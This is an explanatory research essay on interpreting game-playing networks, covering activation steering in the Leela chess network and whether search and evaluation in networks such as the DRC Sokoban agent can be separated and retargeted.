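If caution overrides the look-ahead, weakening it should bring the right moves back. Sandmann and colleagues calculated, for each Stockfish term, how the activations after a given layer would have to change to raise the full network's score on that term most quickly. They averaged this direction over all 64 squares and 10,000 ordinary positions, and scaled the result to a vector *v* of length 1. They then changed the activations on every square by the same amount:

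*h*(new) = *h* + α · *L* · *v*

*L* is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. With α = −0.5, the change is half as long as a typical activation vector and points away from the concept. The change is large, but it is the same for every square and every puzzle, so it can't contain the solutions.

The most effective edit, made after layer 13, reduced the weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers chose the edit's strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits, so the gain doesn't come from tuning the strength to the test puzzles. Edits using random vectors did much worse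 under the same procedure.

The edit then recovered 71.7% of the large set of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose it.

Steering much earlier worked almost as well. An edit after layer 2 that favoured exposing the enemy king raised the share of general puzzles solved to 92.1%, although the network then failed 186 that it had solved before. In the forgotten puzzles that the edit recovered, the middle layers' choices hardly changed, and about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early edit therefore seems to work mostly by weakening the late override, and much less by helping the network find better lines.

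### Checking the value head and the training target

The value head rates the position after the right move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This suggests that the network's choice of the wrong move isn't due to a poor evaluation of the resulting position.

But this comparison makes the value head's task easier, because it is given the board after each move. On the puzzle position itself, it gives an average win probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning, which rises to 99.8% once the queen has captured on f1.

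The value head's low estimates match the policy head's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues weighted the value head's estimate after each legal move by the policy head's probability for that move. This gave an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. They take this as a sign that the two heads are consistent with each other.

The value head's low estimate also suggests that both heads miss the win. Tree search chose the moves in the games that trained the value head, and a player using that search would nearly always find the winning move in these puzzles. A value head that made full use of the look-ahead should therefore give a much higher estimate. If look-ahead does reach the value head, it often isn't enough to correct that estimate. Reading the value head after each layer, as the researchers did with the policy head, could show whether its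 estimate also rises in the middle of the network and then falls.

The researchers also tested whether the training objective could explain the network's preference for quiet moves. Leela's policy head learns to match the search's visit counts, so it would have learned to prefer those moves if the search had preferred them. The researchers ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have corrected the network, but they probably never came up.

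By the same standard, the policy read after layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. This figure is high partly because the researchers selected puzzles where the final output was wrong and an earlier layer was right. The layer 13 policy was closer in only 7.3% of the puzzles Leela solves.

### Three explanations

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead computes the right solution and that learned preferences for safety override it. On this account, planning and preference are distinct, and an experimenter can adjust one without the other. The edit after layer 13 supports this in one respect, because it changes the network's choice while leaving most of its look-ahead fixed. Only the last layer and the output heads receive the changed activations, so everything the network computed in layers 0 to 13, including in L12H12, stays the same.

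Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which is harder to explain this way. The reported percentages imply that the general set had about 700 such puzzles, and that they account for about 240 of the 519 gains. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from puzzles where the layer readings showed no sign that the network had found the answer and then rejected it.

The network may have represented the winning lines in these puzzles without ever ranking the first move at the top. A puzzle whose winning move always ranked second would count as never solved, and a small amount of steering could move it to first. Steering may instead have only made the network favor riskier moves. The right move in most puzzles is a risky one, so the network would solve more of them even if it calculated nothing extra.

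The researchers tested a simple version of this second possibility, that the safety terms just pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms that better distinguished such moves also tended to be better at recovering forgotten puzzles when used for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.45. But reducing the weight on the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicted, so that edit does something more specific than promoting captures, though it may still promote risk in general.

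The altered boards from the patching experiment would make a better test. If the steered network plays the sacrifice on the original board but avoids it on altered boards where the sacrifice fails, its choice still depends on how the line turns out. If it sacrifices on both, steering has mainly made it more likely to sacrifice, whether or not the sacrifice works. A tournament would also help, because a network that sacrifices indiscriminately should do worse in whole games even if it does better on puzzles.

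Another explanation is that two learned evaluations compete, and that one of them is already part of the look-ahead. As in the knight puzzle, the signal that patching detects may include an evaluation of the line as good. The last layer then weighs this evaluation against another that favours safe moves. Both come from training to win at ordinary chess, and steering changes their relative weight.

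The last layer's other effects fit this explanation well. In the puzzles Leela solves, the policy read after layer 13 gets the first move right only 76.7% of the time, and the last layer corrects the rest. Over whole games, the policy read after layer 13 is about 600 rating points weaker than the full network and would score roughly 3% against it, so the last layer must do more than suppress good moves. Its preference for safe moves seems to be part of a broader adjustment that is usually right, and nobody has isolated the part that goes wrong. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements this preference.

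The layer readings may also be misleading. The policy head was trained on the output of layer 14, but the researchers applied it to the output of earlier layers. In normal use, later layers might transform those activations so much that the top-ranked move at layer 12 has no clear meaning. The rankings of legal moves give some reason for concern, since they bear little relation to the final ranking until about layer 12, whereas in the language model GPT-2 the rankings approach the final one fairly steadily. And with so many layers to choose from, the right move will sometimes rank first by accident.

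This objection probably applies to some forgotten puzzles, especially those where the right move ranks first only in the early layers, but it can't explain them all. The moves read from deeper layers are stronger, and cutting a single look-ahead weight changes the reading after layer 13 as we would expect if that reading reflected real computation. The evidence from patching and probes uses intermediate readings only to choose the puzzles.

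Competing evaluations seem to be the most likely explanation overall, with misleading readings responsible for some cases. Planning and preference are distinct in a limited sense, because an experimenter can change the final balance between evaluations without disturbing the earlier look-ahead. But there is no evidence that the look-ahead itself is free of preferences.

All the causal experiments used a single network, and Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever that network represents. Leela normalises after each addition, which might also contribute to the override. The researchers can't rule this out because no Leela network uses the other common method, normalising before each step.

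### Why weakening the override doesn't supply a new goal

Suppose the last layer gives each move two scores, one for how well its line turns out and one for safety, and adds them. A winning sacrifice gets 3 for its line and −2 for safety, a total of 1. A quiet move gets 0 and 1.5, so the network plays it instead. If we halve the safety scores, the sacrifice totals 3 − 1 = 2 and the quiet move 0.75, so the network sacrifices. The line scores haven't changed, so in this simple picture we have adjusted preference separately from look-ahead.

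Now suppose we want the network to keep as many pawns as possible until move 40. No weighting of the two scores expresses this goal, because neither counts future pawns. We would have to add a third score, and calculating it would require the number of pawns that survive in each line. The network's earlier layers may not have followed the relevant lines at all, since they learned to find winning lines. An edit after layer 13 comes too late to change which lines those layers follow.

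The steering experiments also kept the network's original goal of winning at ordinary chess. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved when the network found the winning line, so the edit made the network better at what it was trained to do.

When the researchers steered the network after layer 2, more layers remained to work out new lines. But in the forgotten puzzles this recovered, the middle layers' choices stayed much the same, and most of the effect appeared at the end of the network. Steering early is therefore not enough on its own to make the network plan differently. A different early edit might still redirect the look-ahead, since this one aimed at ordinary attacking chess.

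The method also builds each steering vector from the change that a single move makes to a Stockfish term, which leaves out the move's later consequences. Suppose move A keeps all eight pawns for now but lets the opponent capture three of them by force, while move B gives up one pawn immediately and keeps the other seven safe. A vector built from the immediate change in pawn count would favour A. A player who searched ahead with the new goal of keeping pawns would choose B, which leaves seven pawns instead of five.

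Positions like this could test whether steering ever redirects the look-ahead. An experimenter could build a vector for keeping pawns, apply it at each layer in turn, and see whether the network starts to choose moves like B. She would need positions where B looks worse by ordinary chess standards, so that the network wouldn't choose it just by playing to win. If the network chose B anyway, but stopped when she cut the attention weights that carry information back from later moves, that would be good evidence that Leela's look-ahead can serve a goal it wasn't trained for.

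## Whether a distributed representation can be split into search and evaluation

All the experiments so far depend on the assumption that something in the network counts as its search and something else counts as its evaluation, but researchers have to supply those labels themselves. They could disagree, for example, about whether the strength of a mark in a path channel is a score or part of the plan. If several ways of dividing the same activations fit the evidence equally well, it isn't clear what it means to replace the evaluation and keep the search.

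### Many planners fit one policy

Suppose an agent first goes left or right. Left leads to a choice between end points l1 and l2, and right leads to a choice between r1 and r2. The reward is 10 at l1, 5 at r1, and 0 at l2 and r2. The agent goes left and then to l1. These moves are consistent with maximising reward, with minimising a quantity that equals −10 at l1, −5 at r1, and 0 at l2 and r2, and with always going to l1 whatever the rewards are.

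*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about inferring what humans want from what they do, but its proof shows that this ambiguity exists for any agent. The paper defines a planner *p* as any function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function fit an agent's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the agent's policy. For every policy and every reward function, at least one planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

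A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
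- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Each of these adds only a few lines to a program that produces π. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can compute π from them. If a sensible planner and reward fit, reversing both gives another pair that is almost as simple and has the opposite reward. All of this assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the useless ones.

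The agent's behaviour under its training reward gives us only *p*(*R*). To retarget the agent to a new reward *R*′, we need to know *p*(*R*′), and explanations that give the same *p*(*R*) can give different *p*(*R*′). The reversed explanation is harmless, because someone who believed it would install −*R*′ in a planner that minimises, and get the same behaviour as someone who installed *R*′ in a planner that maximises. But if the planner always returns π, no new reward would ever change the agent's behaviour. If the planner looks only at immediate reward, retargeting would work only if the experimenter supplied a reward for the right move in every position, which would require her to solve the level herself first.

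### What looking inside can settle

Examining the network's internals rules out some of these explanations. The DRC agent forms routes on levels it has never seen and abandons those that hit a wall, so it clearly computes its moves instead of looking them up in a table. But this doesn't show that the computation takes a reward as an input. An agent could plan elaborately to put boxes on targets without having any way to substitute another reward. Its planner's output would then not depend on the reward, as with the useless planner.

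Two agents could also behave identically but differ in whether their objective can be replaced. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. A two-layer network with one weight per layer can compute 6*x* by multiplying by 2 and then by 3, or by 1 and then by 6. Larger networks of this kind can produce identical outputs from hidden layers that differ in what a linear decoder can read and in how sensitive they are to noise, so observing only the networks' behavior would not reveal these differences.

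Internal evidence can be ambiguous too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logical functions and then searched exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its output had to be 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It might do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

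Eighty-five circuits, or parts of the network, could each perform the whole task with everything else removed. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons. A second analysis started with two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

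The number of rival explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several functions at once, up to four. This may be because the network had less spare capacity for each function. If the same is true of goals, an agent trained on a single objective, like the DRC agent, would have more rival explanations than one trained on several. However, this is a large extrapolation from such small networks.

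### Different circuits, same computation

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because two circuits can have different parts and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits from five language models performing a copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one set of words also helped with the others, which suggests that the models process rare and common words in the same way. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two different rules.

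*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying several defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Two competing maps of the DRC agent's "evaluation" might therefore describe one mechanism, or they might predict different results for the same edit, and the only way to find out is to make the edit.

Networks can also store the same information more than once. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied language models answering two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.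 Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, he found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. An experimenter who replaced one copy of an evaluation might therefore see little change because the network was still using another copy, and wrongly conclude that the part she edited did not hold the evaluation.

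A second experiment by Yavuz shows how ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that later layers needed, and he found no sign that they carried anything specific to the question. Similarly, zeroing a component of a game-playing network might spoil its choice of routes even if the component evaluates nothing. Swapping in the component's activations from another level would be a useful check. (These are small models and a single-author preprint, and Yavuz didn't confirm the separate subsets by having the models write out their answers.)

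*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) recommends stating what operation a component performs and testing the predictions that follow. For example, if a signal in the DRC agent evaluates routes, changing it should affect which routes survive, but the agent should still represent a box pushed right as moving one square to the right. If the edit also disturbs how the agent represents that move, it has changed more than an evaluation.

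### Mappings that can find any algorithm

Search and evaluation might each be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron represents either. To look for them, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a network's activations into new coordinates. They choose one or more coordinates to represent a step in a proposed algorithm, replace their values with those from another input, and translate everything back into ordinary activations. The test counts as a success if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

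Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, this method can match any network to practically any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof requires, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the activations and choose new activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, so the network only passes on a result that the map has computed.

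The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models unfinished sentences in which Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". They then tested whether the models used an algorithm whose one intermediate step records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the tests succeeded 100% of the time even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, the tests came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task.

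With a flexible enough map of the DRC agent's activations, a researcher could probably find a separate planner and evaluator, and might find them in an untrained copy as well. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but a linear map would miss anything the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

### One good split is enough

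A network's search and evaluation are separable if at least one reasonably simple way of dividing the network lets someone replace the evaluation and still get competent search. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to let us predict or control the system, and that is the right standard for retargeting. If several divisions all let an experimenter replace the network's objective, it doesn't matter which one is correct.

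This makes separability easier to prove than to disprove. One successful replacement proves it, whereas a failed one might only mean that the experimenter divided the network in the wrong place. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, so there may be many places to divide the network.

The definition of "simple" has to exclude maps that do the planning themselves. An experimenter could fix the map using only the old objective, then apply it unchanged to new objectives and new levels. She could also apply it to a copy of the network with random weights. If the map appears to yield a plan and a score there too, it would be poor evidence about the trained agent.

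### Three agents with the same behaviour

Even if a network divides well into search and evaluation, replacing the evaluation may work for some objectives and fail for others. For example, in the two-step choice, three agents could all go left and then to l1 under the old rewards but differ in what they store.

The first agent has cached values. It stores 10 for going left, 5 for going right, and a value for each final move, but not how it arrived at these numbers. The second agent does a full search. It stores where each move leads and the reward at each end point, and compares all four routes every time.

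The third agent uses successor features, which lie between the two. Peter Dayan introduced the basic idea in 1993, and Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017) generalised it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent describes each state it reaches by a list of features φ, and a list of weights *w* gives the reward that each feature brings, so the reward is φ · *w*. For each action *a* in each state *s*, the agent stores the features it expects to encounter from then on if it follows its old policy afterwards:

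ψ(*s*, *a*) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here φ₁ describes the next state, φ₂ the one after it, and so on, E stands for the expected value, and γ is the discount. The value of the action is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

Suppose there is one feature for each end point and no discounting. Under the old policy, going left leads to l1 and going right leads to r1, so ψ(left) = (1, 0, 0, 0) and ψ(right) = (0, 0, 1, 0). With *w* = (10, 0, 5, 0), the value of going left is 10 and the value of going right is 5, the same as the cached values.

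Now suppose the reward at l1 drops to 0. We tell each agent about the new rewards but don't let it practise. The agent with successor features changes *w* to (0, 0, 5, 0), gets values of 0 for left and 5 for right, and correctly goes right. The agent with cached values has stored 10 for going left and has no way to connect that number with l1, so it still goes left.

Next, suppose the reward at r1 also drops to 0 and the reward at r2 rises to 10. The best route is now to go right and then to r2. But ψ(right) still predicts that going right leads to r1, because the old policy would go there. With *w* = (0, 0, 0, 10), both first moves have a value of 0.

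| Rewards at l1, l2, r1, r2 | Cached values | Successor features | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 5, 0 | Left, l1 | Left, l1 | Left, l1 |
| 0, 0, 5, 0 | Left, l1 (wrong) | Right, r1 | Right, r1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | Left, l1 (wrong) | Can't choose between left and right | Right, r2 |

The agent with successor features might go right by luck. It would then find r2, since the last move requires no prediction about its later behaviour. If l1 had dropped to 1 instead of 0, the agent would have gone left every time.

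Successor features therefore separate the reward from the predictions, but the predictions still assume a policy chosen for the old objective. They are reliable for a new objective if, after each possible first move, the old policy is still the best way to continue. An experimenter who found *w* in a trained network and tested only the first change would conclude that she could retarget the network's planning, but testing the second would show that her control was much more limited.

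Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies and using whichever gives the highest value. If the agent had also learned the features of a policy that ends at l2 or r2, it would have found the right answer in the last row. But long plans can require many policies. With ten two-way choices in a row, there are 512 ways to continue after each first move, and each policy covers only one of them, so covering them all would take 512 policies.

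### Changing the rewards as a test

Psychologists have long used changes in reward to find out which kind of agent an animal is. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by following it with a drug that makes the rat ill. When the rat can press the lever again, no food arrives, so it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing. A rat that now presses less must have connected the lever with the food and the food with its new value. A rat that presses as much as before is acting on something like a cached value. Adams and Dickinson found in 1981 that rats pressed less after devaluation, but Adams reported a year later that rats with much more training kept pressing.

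This test can't distinguish successor features from full search, because both adapt when a reward changes and the best way to continue stays the same. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used a design that can. People learned two chains of states. State 1 led to 3 and then to 5, which paid 10, while state 2 led to 4 and then to 6, which paid 1. In the next phase, they started from the middle states, so they never saw states 1 and 2 while something changed:

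- **Reward revaluation:** the payments at 5 and 6 swapped.
- **Transition revaluation:** the payments stayed the same, but 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5.

State 2 became the better starting state whether the rewards or the transitions changed, and the researchers then tested which starting state people preferred. Someone relying on cached values would still prefer state 1 in both cases, while someone who searched fully would switch to state 2. Someone using successor predictions would switch only when the rewards changed, because after a change in transitions they would still expect state 1 to lead to state 5. People revised their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the transitions changed. The researchers concluded that humans probably combine successor predictions with full search.

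Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on a two-step task with changing rewards, then froze its weights. Its choices still adapted to new rewards as we would expect from a planner with a model of where each move leads. But the network received the rewards as an input, and they had varied throughout training, so training favored learning to use them. The network might also have learned a rule that maps recent outcomes directly to the next move.

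In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) included both kinds of revaluation in their tests of eight language models, describing the changes in words. They found failures such as routes through connections that didn't exist. Those models are now several generations old. In any case, a reward described in a prompt is like a target drawn on a Sokoban level, because both are inputs the network has already learned to use.

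The published experiments on the DRC agent and Leela include no test of this kind, and it would be hard to run one. These networks don't receive rewards during play, so they can't discover that a reward has changed the way a rat discovers that food now makes it ill. An experimenter could train the DRC agent briefly on levels that are one push from the end, with new rewards for that push, and then test it on full levels. Planning whole routes for the new rewards would look like successful revaluation, but the agent uses the same kernels on every square, so training on the last push would also change how it handles every earlier push. The experimenter would have to restrict the training to something that affects only the end of a route, and to do that she would already need to know where the evaluation is.

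### Which kind of agent the path channels resemble

The DRC agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because how it adapts depends on what changes. Moving a target in the picture from l1 to r2 is like the hardest change in the two-step example, since both the best first move and the best second move change. The agent should adapt to this, because it builds a new route backwards from wherever a target appears. When a target moves, it behaves more like full search than like successor features.

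The network behaves like an agent with cached values when the penalty for a step changes. If walking no longer carried a penalty and pushing carried a large one, the picture would not show the change. The preference for routes that finish first is built into the kernels, which would go on favouring the same routes. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the competition between routes is biased. The box-down channel reinforces itself more strongly than the box-right channel, which breaks ties between equally good routes. This preference is stored in the weights, like a cached value, and no change to the target marks would remove it.

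### Splitting a mark into a plan and a score

Storing a route and judging it may seem fused only because of the coordinates researchers use, in which each mark helps with both. Suppose one channel held a plan signal plus a score, and another held the same plan signal minus the score. If their values were 0.9 and 0.7, neither channel would look like a pure plan or a pure score, but half their sum would give the plan, 0.8, and half their difference would give the score, 0.1. A linear change of basis can't split a single number, but the DRC agent has 20 box-movement channels, so there are many combinations to try.

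The competition between routes gives us a real case to work through. Taufeeque and colleagues followed it through training and found that it takes shape after only about 19 million of the two billion steps. It then keeps getting stronger. By the end, the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves is about 0.5, and the average weight between different directions is about −0.2. Ignoring everything else in the network, suppose a box-down mark is 0.9 and a box-right mark on the same square is 0.7. After one round:

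- box-down becomes 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.31;
- box-right becomes 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.17.

The sum of the two marks falls from 1.6 to 0.48, a factor of 0.3, and the difference falls from 0.2 to 0.14, a factor of 0.7. These factors would be the same for any starting marks, so in this simplified picture the sum and the difference don't affect each other. The sum roughly measures the amount of activity on the square, and the difference shows which direction is stronger.

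A change of basis separates some of the information here, but it leaves the plan and its score together in one number, the difference. The sign of the difference gives the direction the box will go, and its size shows how strongly that direction is favored.

The real network also mixes the new coordinates together again, because it squashes each channel separately. Its next step therefore depends on the original channels and not only on their sum or their difference. The activations can always be described in another basis. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing the basis of a circuit's variables, and adjusting its functions to match, gives a different circuit that is just as faithful. So even if plan and score look separate in some basis, they would also have to stay separate as the network runs.

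The estimates in A\* steer its search, but we would still call its search and evaluation separable. A\* keeps a square with a bad score in memory, along with the route that led there, and can return to it if the score improves. In the path channels, a bad enough score removes the mark, and the agent has to grow that part of the route again. This suggests that the sharing is functional and not just a matter of coordinates, because the agent abandons a route by weakening the same marks that store it.

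The long-term channels are a partial exception, because they let the agent keep a later push in its plan without prioritizing it now. But negative values can erase marks in these channels too, so the channels separate a push from its timing, but not from the judgement that its route has failed.

An experimenter could test this more directly by measuring how long a rejected route takes to return. She would look for a simple combination of channels that tracks how strongly a route is winning, lower it until the agent chose another route, and then restore it. If the agent stores routes apart from their scores, the first route should return immediately, whatever its length. If the score is part of the route, the agent would have to grow the route again from both ends, and longer routes would take more ticks to return. She would have to restore only the score, because restoring all the old activations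 would itself put the route back. She would also need to check whether the long-term channels had kept a copy of the route.
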